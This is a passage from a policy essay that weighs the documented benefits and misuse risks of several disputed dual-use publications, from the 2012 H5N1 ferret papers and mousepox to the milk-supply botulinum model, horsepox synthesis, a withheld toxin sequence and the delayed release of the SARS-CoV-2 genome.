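The markers are less dependable than they look in a list. A change that matters in one strain may do little in another, and Adam and colleagues cite tests in which the combination that worked in 2012 did not have the same effect in a more recent strain. Colin Russell, a Cambridge scientist who had used the two papers' data to model how H5N1 might evolve, concluded in 2012 that nobody could calculate the risk of a pandemic precisely. At the 2014 symposium, he warned that people who concentrated on the known changes might overlook other dangerous ones. The epidemiologist Christophe Fraser agreed that people with incomplete knowledge could dismiss a dangerous virus because it lacked the expected markers. One participant suggested that scientists could have made this mistake with the 2009 pandemic virus if they had seen it first in animals.

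Fouchier protested at the symposium that people were expecting a lot from papers published only two years earlier, when the follow-up work had twice had to stop for long periods. He added that surveillance laboratories were already using tests from his research to examine how a virus behaves, which avoids some of the trouble with reading its genes. This defence of the science is fair, but it puts the main benefit further in the future than the board's majority suggested in 2012.

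### Vaccines: the Cambodian decision

In 2012 specialists were even more doubtful about vaccines. Richard Webby, a flu researcher at St. Jude, told *Nature* he was "100% sure" nobody would increase vaccine production because of two experimental viruses (CIDRAP). An industry representative agreed that companies would wait for a real pandemic strain and government orders. Albert Osterhaus, one of Fouchier's co-authors, accepted this but saw a smaller benefit. He thought screening for the changes could identify wild viruses worth turning into seed strains, the stocks from which manufacturers grow vaccine. Having those strains ready could save time at the start of a pandemic.

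Something close to this happened in 2013, when H5N1 infected 26 people in Cambodia and killed 14. The CDC sent a team, which found that many patients' viruses had some of the changes seen in the laboratory strain. WHO then coordinated development of a candidate vaccine. Schultz-Cherry, whose hospital helps WHO choose flu vaccine strains, said at the 2014 symposium that the genetic markers were the persuasive reason for developing it.

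This is the best-documented benefit of the papers. It involves a specific decision made outside the laboratories that did the work, and a scientist at an institution that takes part in such decisions explained it. It falls somewhat short of the earlier standard, because Schultz-Cherry credited gain-of-function research in general, and the link between the Cambodian viruses and the 2012 experiments comes from Adam and colleagues. The outbreak also killed more than half of the people known to be infected, so it might have prompted a vaccine without any markers.

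Even if the markers were decisive in the Cambodian case, publication may not have been necessary. The CDC and WHO's flu centres would have been near the top of any list of vetted readers, and they learned of the findings through journals because nobody had built another channel. The case therefore supports getting such results to health agencies more strongly than it supports publishing them for everyone.

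The practical gain was modest. Adam and colleagues report an estimate that the quick response cut at least a month from the time needed to bring a vaccine to market. Production would still have taken three to six months, which they considered too long to affect the peak of an epidemic. Investigators later concluded that the virus had not spread between people, and that the worrying changes had arisen inside patients after infection rather than in poultry. The alarm was reasonable given what officials knew at the time, but the markers turned out not to indicate an imminent pandemic.

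Getting a vaccine a month earlier could matter a great deal in a pandemic. Philip Dormitzer, then at the vaccine maker Novartis, cited an estimate from the 2009 pandemic that each week by which vaccine arrived sooner would have prevented 300,000 to 430,000 cases in the United States. If that held for a similar pandemic, four weeks would prevent roughly 1.2 to 1.7 million. But his account suggests there were easier ways to save the time. Novartis and its partners could prepare a new vaccine virus in about a week, and then lost months to permits and other rules before a large clinical trial. Manufacturers had used the same method to make at least 26 H5N1 strains safe to work with, yet the 27th would often have to go through months of the same checks.

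Vaccine specialists at the symposium disagreed about the research as a whole. The virologist Robert Lamb said the argument that it was useful for vaccines and drugs was overused and oversold. Peter Hale of the Foundation for Vaccine Research said that people kept repeating the claim without evidence, and that any benefit was tiny and remote. Dormitzer thought that genetic knowledge would help future manufacturers move faster, but conceded that the existing system, which relied on decades-old techniques, did not need this research.

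Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that an earlier vaccine would reach most people at risk. She said no epidemic vaccine had ever reached the world's poor in time to help, and H5N1 was most entrenched in countries that could least afford doses.

### Proof that the threat was real

The experiments did change scientific opinion on one question, whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Virologists had disagreed about this before 2011. NSABB's members advised against full publication but wrote that the answer was very important and that the world could now prepare. Every expert Butler consulted agreed that the warning was useful. Capua called it the most important message of the exercise and hoped it would bring money for controlling the virus in poultry.

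The proof had limits. The Geneva group noted that the studies did not estimate how likely such a virus was to arise in nature, and some viruses that spread among ferrets do not spread among people. Fraser later pointed out that health agencies had recognised H5N1 as a threat well before the experiments, so the new finding was that the danger was more plausible than some scientists had thought.

Little seems to have changed as a result. Researchers hoped in 2012 that the warning would lead governments to pay for better surveillance and for vaccines that took less than six months to make. In 2014 Fraser was still describing large gaps in surveillance. In 2017 Adam and colleagues were still calling for investment in diagnostic tests, and vaccine makers still grew most flu vaccine in eggs. Some programmes may have received money because of the papers, but nobody in these debates named one.

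Any benefit from the warning came from doing the experiments and announcing the result, and did not require full publication. Fouchier had already given the warning at a conference in Malta, and the shortened papers that NSABB proposed in December would have repeated it to everyone.

### The outbreak in American dairy cattle

In 2024 H5N1 turned up in dairy cattle in the United States for the first time. By December it had infected more than 60 people there, most of them workers on dairy and poultry farms. The outbreak was an obvious occasion to use the 2012 findings to guide decisions.

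An NIH spokesperson told Undark that month that earlier experiments had taught scientists which changes "represent a greater threat to humans". Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, said the two teams had found different changes with comparable effects on the virus. Researchers now check new H5N1 viruses for changes of that kind, he said, and prioritize the viruses that have them for risk assessment and vaccine development. Lipsitch, however, doubted that the laboratory's changes would be the ones to arise in nature, and said the research had produced no new information that anyone could have used for countermeasures in humans.

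Lipsitch's second claim seems too strong, because Schultz-Cherry says such information did help start work on a vaccine in the Cambodian case. But the NIH spokesperson and Sutton were describing a general practice, and neither cited a decision about the cattle outbreak that it had changed. One major measure that December, a federal order to test the nation's milk, depended on knowing that the virus was in cows, and that knowledge came from testing cows. Imperiale's suggestion that health authorities begin stockpiling H5N1 vaccine didn't require a ferret experiment either.

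By then H5N1 had infected foxes, skunks, raccoons, mink and seals, and Sutton took this as a sign that it had gained some ability to spread within those species. These natural infections support the experiments' broad conclusion that H5N1 can adapt to mammals, and so provided much of the warning that the laboratories had given in 2011. But the surveillance claim depends on whether the virus is evolving by the route that either team found, and the infections don't show that.

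These statements date from December 2024, and the outbreak continued after that. A stronger case for the papers would need evidence from 2025 or 2026, such as minutes showing that an agency ordered a vaccine or raised its risk rating because a virus from cattle carried a mutation known from the 2012 work but not from field samples.

### Misuse, and whether anyone repeated the work

No public record shows that anyone has used either paper for an attack or tried to. Ralph Baric, an American virologist who has defended such research, told Undark that its downside was a published "template" for making flu spread more easily between ferrets. His concern is about what someone might do with it.

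It is unclear whether another laboratory has independently repeated either experiment from start to finish. Scientists have built on the findings by testing the known changes in a more recent strain, but that is different from reproducing the original result. Defenders began work on a candidate vaccine in Cambodia about a year after publication, but without a firm date for a repetition, it is impossible to say whether defence was faster.

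A shortage of published repeats would be poor evidence of how difficult the work is, because few scientists have had permission to try it, and an attacker would not need permission. Imperiale told Undark that there had been "very, very few" experiments of this kind, and NIH said in December 2024 that it was funding none. When Sutton proposed in 2018 to study whether certain changes would help H7N9 spread between ferrets, the review took three years, and NIH then allowed him to work only with a weakened virus.

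## Five other disputed publications and their outcomes

Five other publications, which appeared between 2001 and 2018, drew protests similar to those over the bird flu papers. Their supporters said they would warn the world of a danger, lead to new drugs and vaccines, or push an industry to protect itself. Enough time has passed to check most of these claims.

### Mousepox, 2001

Two Australian scientists, Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, wanted to control wild mice by making them infertile. They altered the mousepox virus and found to their surprise that the new version killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, though it is not a human disease, and someone might be able to alter smallpox in a similar way so that it escaped the vaccine.

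The scientists had told two review committees beforehand that a deadlier virus was possible but unlikely. Neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. After getting the result, Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress it. The Australian government did not object either, because the work did not violate the biological weapons treaty, which forbids making weapons but has no rule about publishing research.

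They published partly as a warning. Their press release discussed what the result meant for biological warfare and called for stronger treaties, which East Bay Express' *Publish and Perish?* describes as almost unheard of at the time. Lewis and colleagues recount that the Australian government worried another laboratory might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. They also mention stories of researchers who had destroyed their virus stocks after similar surprises and told nobody. If the stories are true, those researchers left other laboratories to make the same discovery by accident.

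Some critics thought that information about how to manipulate a virus as deadly as smallpox could only endanger society. Others, from the authors' own institution, said the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Jackson has said that four earlier papers reported a comparable effect in another animal virus. Those papers had caused no controversy, and the journal expected none this time. This paper was received differently largely because of publicity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ramshaw had mentioned the work and its implications for the smallpox vaccine to *New Scientist*, which timed an article to coincide with the paper, and Jackson thought the article sensationalised the result. The coverage explained the result's significance to non-specialists, though a specialist could have learned the main point from the earlier papers.

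The US government would almost certainly have stockpiled smallpox drugs even if Jackson and Ramshaw had published nothing, although the most common argument for their paper is that it led to those drugs. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts thought the paper helped the security field by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough. But the search for drugs was already under way. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine had named it as one of the main reasons to keep the last stocks of the smallpox virus, and the anthrax letters of 2001 then brought in far more money than the paper could have. American regulators approved one smallpox drug in 2018 and another in 2021, and the government stockpiles both.

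The narrower claim that publication led to useful research on treatments holds up better. Researchers later tested treatments against an altered mousepox virus and found that two drugs together could save infected mice when neither vaccination nor a single drug could. Nobody would have run that test without knowing about the original result. But an American team had made its own version of the virus by 2003, about two years after publication, while the evidence for the drug combination came out only in 2011. That gap is almost exactly the unfavourable one in the earlier hypothetical. The evidence also comes only from mice, and no public record shows that it changed what any government bought.

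The paper had more effect on oversight. In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, which used the mousepox and poliovirus papers as leading examples and recommended a national advisory board. The government created NSABB that year. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit the 2004 report with introducing the phrase "dual use dilemma". The board's creation is a change outside the laboratory that can be traced to the published paper. It is an odd benefit, though, because the board's job was to manage the risk from papers like this one.

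No attack or attempted attack is known to have drawn on the paper, despite recurring fears that terrorists would copy it.

### Poliovirus, 2002

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer and his colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without starting from a natural sample. Nobody had made a virus this way before. The Pentagon's research agency helped pay for the work, and Wimmer presented it partly as a warning, because destroying every sample of a virus would no longer guarantee that it was gone.

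Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, said that "any third-rate terrorist" could do the same, according to East Bay Express. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for printing what he considered a blueprint. But other virologists had expected for years that such an experiment would work, so they thought it had created a scare without teaching anyone much.

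Racaniello's remark overstated how easy the work was, since Wimmer's group had studied poliovirus for decades. But critics were also wrong to complain that everyone already knew it was possible. East Bay Express had interviewed a virologist whose own laboratory had published methods for reviving viruses. He first argued that a terrorist would need to have the virus already. When the reporter pointed out that this was no longer true, he conceded the point but said it would take "forever". If someone so close to the subject hadn't thought it through, many officials probably hadn't either.

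The main defensive benefit people credit to the paper is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer. Few companies did this systematically in 2002. NSABB took up the subject after researchers rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and in 2006 it recommended that the government develop screening guidance. A group of leading manufacturers agreed on a common screening procedure in 2009, and the US health department issued voluntary guidance the following year. These advisers and officials had proof from the synthesis experiments that the danger was practical.

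It is hard to say how much sooner screening came because of them. DNA was getting cheaper every year, scientists in the new field of synthetic biology were proposing safeguards, and a newspaper investigation in 2006 embarrassed the industry by showing how little some companies checked. Screening would probably have come anyway, perhaps a few years later. The wait would still have mattered, because the genomes of many dangerous viruses were already public. Brian Mahy, a CDC virologist who helped to sequence smallpox in the early 1990s, told East Bay Express that his team had debated whether to publish the sequence and decided it belonged in the public domain. The poliovirus experiment drew attention to the risk that such decisions had created, which nobody had yet managed.

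As with the bird flu warning, this benefit came from the announcement and did not require the methods.

Two other claims are weaker. One is that the work changed plans for ending polio vaccination, because a virus that can be made again could return after eradication. Health agencies had more pressing reasons to keep vaccinating, including the continued spread of polio and the outbreaks that the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally causes. The other claim is that the work led to new vaccine candidates. Wimmer's group did go on to design weakened viruses as possible vaccines, and some have reached human trials. This is a real benefit of the research, but it depended mainly on the group's own skills and on cheaper DNA, and would have been possible even if *Science* had printed only a summary.

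Nobody is known to have misused the paper. An attacker would have had little reason to make poliovirus, since most people are vaccinated against it. Critics were worried about other viruses, so the lack of a poliovirus attack does not show that they were wrong.

### A toxin attack on the milk supply, 2005

The next dispute was over a mathematical model rather than an experiment. Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and his student Yifan Liu modeled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the American milk supply. In the model's worst cases, hundreds of thousands of people swallowed a dangerous dose. Wein wanted the industry to adopt more protection, including a quick test of milk deliveries. He estimated that the test would add about a cent to the price of a half-gallon, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005).

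*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May 2005. After the US health department objected, the journal held the paper back for about a month, then published it without substantive changes (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*). Stewart Simonson, the department's head of emergency preparedness, had called the paper a "road map for terrorists" in a letter to the academy, according to Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, did not think the objection was strong enough to justify withholding the paper.

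Alberts gave two reasons. He said that much of the information was already on the internet, so terrorists would learn nothing new, and that open analysis would make the country safer. The first reason weakens the second, because defenders could have searched the internet too. Wein's reason was better, because it relied on public pressure that a private briefing could not have created. He told Check that a published weakness lets the public put pressure on officials who delay, and that he had seen "no perceptible move" in government or industry from thinking about accidental contamination to thinking about sabotage.

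The industry disputed his account of its practices. The day after publication, three dairy organisations said they had been working with the government on such threats since the September 2001 attacks. They listed new seals for milk tankers and extra safeguards in pasteurisation, and said that what Wein described was now "highly unlikely or impossible", according to Progressive Grocer. The Stanford Graduate School of Business acknowledged that voluntary changes in pasteurisation since 2001 might make his estimates too high. If the industry's account is right, many of the improvements came before the paper and were not a response to it. But the industry was trying to reassure customers, so it had an obvious motive to say it had acted first.

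Some dairy processors responded to the paper by heating milk well beyond the legal minimum, which makes this one of the few cases in which a disputed publication demonstrably changed what companies did. The extra heating may have been a mistake, because food-safety researchers later found that *Listeria*, a bacterium that can contaminate milk after pasteurisation, grew faster in milk that had been heated more. They estimated that if the whole industry adopted the practice, annual deaths from listeriosis caused by such milk would rise from 18 to 670, though the range of uncertainty was wide. At that rate, if an attack would kill 5,000 people, the extra heating would have to prevent one attack about every eight years to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

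The figure of 5,000 deaths comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which took it from Wein and Liu. In 2013 the FDA proposed rules to protect food from deliberate contamination and had to compare their costs with their benefits, although no catastrophic attack had ever happened. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2015) describes how the FDA used the paper to model an attack in which 100,000 people fell ill. On those assumptions, the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one such attack every 350 to 730 years.

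The economic case for the rules rested almost entirely on preventing a rare disaster like the one Wein and Liu had modelled. In its analysis of the final version, *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, the FDA calculated that stopping one catastrophic attack every 270 to 470 years would be enough to justify the rules economically. If they stopped only attacks of the kind the United States had actually experienced, they would have to stop 28 to 48 a year.

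Even so, the paper probably was not decisive. A 2011 law had already required the FDA to write such rules, and the Mercatus Center concluded that the agency seemed to have chosen its proposal before analysing the alternatives. Most companies had three years to comply with the final rules. The rules cover dairy plants but not farms, although Congress had specifically allowed the FDA to include farms (Detlefsen, 2016, *Dairy processing facilities must follow new FDA intentional adulteration rule*). The FDA told commenters that its approach reflected more than ten years of work with industry, which would have begun around the time of the paper or earlier.

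No one is known to have used the model to plan an attack. The dispute's one immediate effect on publishing was to show how little guidance journals had. PNAS had followed a security review procedure that many journals agreed to in 2003, and Elisa Harris of the University of Maryland told Check that the agreement plainly wasn't enough. Alberts suggested that NSABB, which was due to hold its first meeting the day after the news report appeared, use the paper as a case study, and within three months the board had a harder case to consider.

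### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 50 million people. Scientists spent years piecing together the virus's genome from victims' preserved tissue. In October 2005, a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the CDC reported in *Science* that it had rebuilt the virus and tested it in animals. *Nature* published the last part of the genome the same week. The researchers wanted to know why the virus had been so deadly and whether modern drugs and vaccines would work against it.

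Senior health officials asked NSABB to review the work shortly before publication. The board voted unanimously in favour of publication and asked the authors to explain the public health benefits and safety precautions more fully. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published the paper even without the board's approval. In *The New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called publication of the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to releasing the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Richard Ebright also objected.

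Peter Palese, one of the scientists who rebuilt the virus, made the boldest claim for the result in *Nature* in January 2012, while defending full publication of the bird flu papers. He wrote that publishing the 1918 work in full had drawn in many researchers, who showed that the virus was vulnerable to the seasonal vaccine and common flu drugs. In his view, this had removed the fear that someone would recreate the virus and release it on an unprotected world.

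The tests did show much of what Palese said, but some of the crucial ones came before 2005. In 2002 Tumpey, Palese and others reported that existing drugs worked against laboratory viruses carrying some of the 1918 genes. In 2004 Tumpey's team found that a matching vaccine fully protected mice against such viruses, while vaccines based on more recent strains protected them only partly. The full reconstruction made these findings more certain, but there was already fairly good evidence on whether existing measures would help.

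Most of the evidence about how dangerous the 1918 virus would be today comes from the 2009 pandemic. The 2009 virus resembled the 1918 one in the features that the immune system recognises, and in 2010 researchers showed that the 2009 vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus. By then, hundreds of millions of people had caught the new virus or been offered the vaccine. They probably have some protection against the 1918 virus too, which would make it a much less effective weapon today than in 2005. This helps defenders, but the protection came from the 2009 pandemic and the response to it. The 1918 work allowed scientists to recognise that protection.

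The benefit is also somewhat circular. The original virus had died out, although its descendants had not, so an exact copy was unlikely to return unless a laboratory made one. Learning how to defend against it is most useful if someone else may rebuild it, and publication made rebuilding it easier.

The work could still have helped against other flu viruses, and health officials had a chance to use it in 2009. In early May, when they were trying to judge how dangerous the new virus was, Nancy Cox, the head of the CDC's flu division, told reporters that it lacked the markers of severity found in the 1918 virus. She added that much about the 1918 virus's severity was still not understood. This is a documented case of a health agency using the research, and the finding was reassuring. It isn't clear that it changed any decision, since the CDC went on preparing for a severe pandemic. The same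 genetic check found none of the then-known signs of adaptation to people, even though the virus was already spreading between people in several countries. The list of markers was incomplete, as the bird flu list later proved to be.

The work also helped explain why the elderly were largely spared in 2009, but the explanation came after the main decision about whom to vaccinate first. In July 2009 the CDC's advisers put children and young adults ahead of healthy older people for vaccination. They based this on records of who was falling ill and on blood tests showing that many older people already had antibodies.

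Other well-known lessons from the 1918 pandemic did not depend on rebuilding the virus. Historians and epidemiologists used city records to show that closing schools and banning gatherings early had reduced deaths. Pathologists examined old autopsy samples and found that many victims had died of bacterial pneumonia, which was a reason to stockpile antibiotics. Both findings influenced pandemic planning.

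No known attack or plot has involved the 1918 virus or the paper. But as with any published genome, more people are able to use this one now than in 2005. The main factor offsetting that risk is the growth of immunity since 2009.

### Horsepox, 2018

In the last case, David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that made horsepox, a virus believed to be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, but like mousepox it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone make smallpox. *Science* broke the news in July 2017, and the paper appeared in *PLOS ONE* on 19 January 2018 (Kupferschmidt, 2018, *Critics see only risks, no benefits in horsepox paper*). As with the bird flu work, the news was out before anyone could decide whether to publish the details.

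Tonix, a small New York drug company, funded the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Seth Lederman, its chief executive, told Michigan Public (2018) that historical writings traced Edward Jenner's original vaccine to a disease of horses. Later studies of old vaccine stocks support this history. The team could in principle have requested a natural horsepox sample from a laboratory collection, but making the virus left the company free to use it commercially. That is a reason for a company to choose synthesis, but it does little to justify the risk to the public.

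Critics wrote to journals urging them not to publish the paper (Yong, *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*). Two journals rejected it before *PLOS ONE* accepted it, according to ScienceAlert. The publisher's own committee considered the security risks and decided that the benefits outweighed them (ContagionLive, *Orthopoxvirus Synthesis*). The researchers needed only one willing journal, so the earlier rejections delayed publication but did not prevent it.

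Most of the objections concerned the need for the vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, who directs George Mason University's biodefence programme, argued in the university's *Mason Biodefense Head Sees Little Reason to Recreate Horsepox in Lab* (2018) that the project was poorly justified both scientifically and commercially, because the market for smallpox vaccine was very small and the potential for misuse very large. Others pointed out that two safer vaccines already existed, a Japanese one and MVA. The US government had stockpiled some 28 million doses of MVA, according to Healthed's *Scientists warn world is now "more vulnerable to smallpox"*. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University called publication "a serious mistake".

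The researchers answered that there was no consensus on whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine. They noted that American and Russian laboratories were still using live smallpox for vaccine research, and thought it reasonable to explore other options before governments next renewed their stockpiles. *The Case for More Pox Research*, in Nautilus, also argued that fewer and fewer people had any protection against monkeypox (now called mpox) because countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox, and that hardly anyone was preparing for a larger outbreak.

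That warning was accurate. When mpox spread around the world in 2022 and health agencies urgently needed a vaccine, they used MVA-BN, one of the two that critics had named in 2018. It was a version of the vaccine that the US government had been stockpiling, and American regulators had approved it in 2019. Countries also turned to the other, the Japanese vaccine, which the World Health Organization cleared for emergency use against mpox in 2024.

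Tonix developed a vaccine candidate from its horsepox virus and reported that it protected monkeys against mpox. The company had planned a first human trial in Kenya, but in 2025 it still listed the vaccine as preclinical, meaning that human trials had not begun, so the work has not yet protected anyone. The candidate could still be useful, because demand for MVA-BN has strained global supply, according to the University of Oxford, and scientists have studied smaller doses to make it go further. Another good vaccine would have been welcome in 2022 and might be welcome in the next outbreak.

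The other defence of the project was that it settled whether someone could bring back a virus like smallpox, but most specialists already considered this settled. Wimmer had made poliovirus sixteen years earlier, and in 2015 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that it was no longer possible to rule out the re-creation of smallpox. The horsepox paper may have made the point more vivid to officials and helped those who wanted stricter DNA screening, but it is hard to find a decision it changed.

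There is no known misuse. The current American ban on funding the re-creation of extinct agents would not have stopped this project, because it was Canadian and a private company paid for it.

### The strength of the evidence

The table grades the evidence by the same standard as for the bird flu papers.

| Publication | Best-documented defensive use | Evidence of benefit | Would it have happened anyway? | Evidence of misuse |
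|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Helped prompt US oversight of dual-use research; drug tests in mice | Moderate for oversight, weak for drugs | Smallpox drugs almost certainly; oversight probably | None known |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | Added to the case for screening DNA orders | Moderate | Probably, but perhaps some years later | None known |
| Milk supply, 2005 | Processors heated milk more; FDA used the model | Strong for use, weak for any gain in safety | The FDA's rules, yes; some dairy safeguards came earlier | None known |
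| 1918 influenza, 2005 | CDC compared the 2009 virus with it; vaccine tests in mice | Moderate for knowledge, weak for decisions | Partly, since key drug and vaccine tests came earlier | None known |
| Horsepox, 2018 | A vaccine candidate, untested in people as of 2025 | Weak | Other vaccines met the need | None known |

The mousepox and poliovirus papers, which had the clearest effect on policy, worked as warnings and needed little detail to do so. The milk paper, by contrast, needed to include its calculations, because its recommendations depended on them and outsiders could not otherwise have checked them.

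These five cases became famous because people objected to them, so they are not a random sample of dangerous research, or even of published dangerous research. East Bay Express mentions two papers from the autumn of 2001 that attracted far less attention, one on a flu virus that scientists had made deadlier to mice and the other on the complete genome of the plague bacterium. The mousepox paper also had obscure predecessors. Imperiale and Casadevall write that dual-use research was largely ignored until the bird flu dispute, so for most of this period hardly anyone was looking for other cases.

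This selection of disputed publications probably understates the benefits of pathogen research in general. When a paper quickly leads to a vaccine, people remember it for the vaccine, and few think of it as a security problem. For example, the publication of the COVID-19 genome rarely appears on lists of controversial papers, although it gave anyone with the right skills the sequence of a pandemic virus.

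If critics are good at spotting dangerous papers, the absence of known misuse among the ones they picked is mildly reassuring about the rest. But attackers may not share the critics' judgement. A paper that solves a dull practical problem might help them more than a famous one, and nobody would have thought to watch for its use. The list also omits research that scientists destroyed or kept to themselves, including any work behind the stories told after the mousepox paper about discarded virus stocks.

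## Alternatives to full publication: withholding, delay, selective sharing and early warning

Several of the benefits in these cases required only a warning or a private briefing, so the added value of full publication depends on how well the alternatives work. Scientists and governments have tried four alternatives: leaving out a crucial detail, releasing a result late, telling only the people who can fix the problem, and warning of a danger before anyone can create it. This comparison is rough because it rests on one case of each.

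### Withholding: a toxin that turned out to be treatable

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxin in case of an attack. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health announced the first new type in more than forty years. The team had found it in a sample from a sick baby and reported that existing antitoxins did not work against it. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until someone had a countermeasure. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, and the microbiologist David Relman knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had chosen to withhold findings for security reasons.

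Federal officials needed the bacteria to test their stockpile against the new toxin. The CDC first asked Arnon for them in 2011, and officials from several agencies asked again when they met him in May 2012. That September, Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at NIH, wrote that if the talks stayed unproductive he would "simply declare defeat" on what might be a serious vulnerability. The CDC received the bacteria in January 2014, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

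CDC tests then showed in less than a year that the antitoxin already in the stockpile worked. The CDC's Robert Tauxe explained in NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) that it worked because the toxin was a natural combination of two known types. Susan Maslanka, who led the tests, guessed that the California team had got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin.

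Arnon withheld the sequence because of a mistaken belief that no antitoxin existed, and other laboratories couldn't test that belief without the material he was withholding. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin doubted that the toxin was a new type but couldn't check. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked repeatedly for the sequence and told NPR that even part of it would have helped laboratories around the world recognise patients poisoned by the toxin. Lewis and colleagues add that the restriction would have slowed work on a new antitoxin if one had been needed.

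Most of this delay came from refusing to give the bacteria to government laboratories, which is a separate decision from what a journal prints. The CDC could have tested its antitoxin in 2011 without the sequence being made public. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired NSABB, drew that distinction in a 2015 commentary. He praised the journal for spreading the warning without the dangerous detail, but thought other qualified laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before publication. He also thought Arnon's team could have shared the sequence confidentially under legal agreements. To stop scientists from using security as an excuse to shut out competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the secrecy expire on a fixed date, according to CIDRAP.

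Nobody with a wider view of the risk had decided to withhold the sequence. The California department at first told reporters that federal agencies had asked for it to stay secret, and later admitted this was untrue. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a health department official wrote that the government had not reviewed the manuscripts or recommended withholding anything. One of the journal's peer reviewers had advised against omitting the sequence, because the paper would be of little use to medicine or biodefence without it. The reviewer agreed that immediate release was too risky, and suggested waiting a year or two until a countermeasure existed and then publishing everything.

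The sequence stayed secret for fourteen months, until scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014. They had to work it out again from the bacteria, and they published only after the CDC had told them privately that antitoxin seemed to work. Arnon had worried that someone would obtain the sequence earlier through hacking or California's public records law, so his team deleted emails and kept it off their hard drives. Even perfect security could not have stopped a doctor elsewhere from finding the same bacteria in another patient.

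No one is known to have been harmed while the agencies waited, but that was luck, since it depended on Arnon's claim being wrong. If he had been right, the United States would have lost more than two years it could have spent developing an antitoxin. Lewis and colleagues think the worst plausible outcome of disclosure was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. That seems right for a poison that does not spread from person to person.

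### Delay: the first coronavirus genome

Chinese laboratories had the genome of the COVID-19 virus for up to two weeks before the public did. The main dates are well documented:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Chinese company has most of the genome and alerts officials in Wuhan |
| 28 December | Lili Ren's team in Beijing submits a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a US government database |
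| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has the full genome |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai and two more government laboratories have it too |
| 11 January | Zhang's sequence appears on a public website for virologists |
| 12 January | Chinese government laboratories release theirs |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle the design of a vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives that vaccine |

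Most of the January dates come from internal documents and interviews described in the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak, frustrating the WHO* (2020). China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release and to have several laboratories confirm the result, but the Associated Press blamed tight control of information and competition within the public health system. A later Associated Press investigation (2024) found that by 6 January health officials had closed the laboratory of one scientist who had sequenced the virus.

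Some checking was reasonable. Finding a new virus in one patient doesn't prove that it caused the illness, as the virologist Kristian Andersen told Mueller for *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists*. But by 5 January several laboratories had found the same virus, and Zhang had warned the authorities that it was probably infectious.

The American part of the delay came from routine processing, not secrecy. GenBank staff gave Ren's submission a technical check, asked three days later for more details, and got no reply. The system then deleted the unpublished file on 16 January. Much of the screening was automatic, and nobody at GenBank was looking for a new coronavirus. "You'd never have an ambulance sitting in normal 3 p.m. traffic," the virologist Jeremy Kamil told Mueller. Zhang's sequence was also waiting there. He had submitted it on 5 January, after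 less than 40 hours of sequencing, according to Fortune's *How an overlooked scientific feat led to the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines* (2020).

The early handling of the SARS-CoV-2 genome weakens the usual case for private sharing. An arm of the US government held the sequence for two weeks and did nothing with it, because nobody who understood its significance knew it was there. Once the genome was on a public website, vaccine designers could use it without anyone having to select them as recipients. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* dates the Moderna design to two days after the release and the first trial injection to 63 days after the design.

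The virologist Jesse Bloom thought that work on vaccines could have begun two weeks earlier if Ren's sequence had been public. He called the lost time "a tangible difference in quite a few people's lives", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, a document by Republicans, who had an obvious interest in blaming China. Vaccine design probably did start two weeks late, but the first injections may have been delayed by less. The final trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19, and infections rose steeply in the autumn of 2020, so a trial that began two weeks sooner might have finished only a few days sooner.

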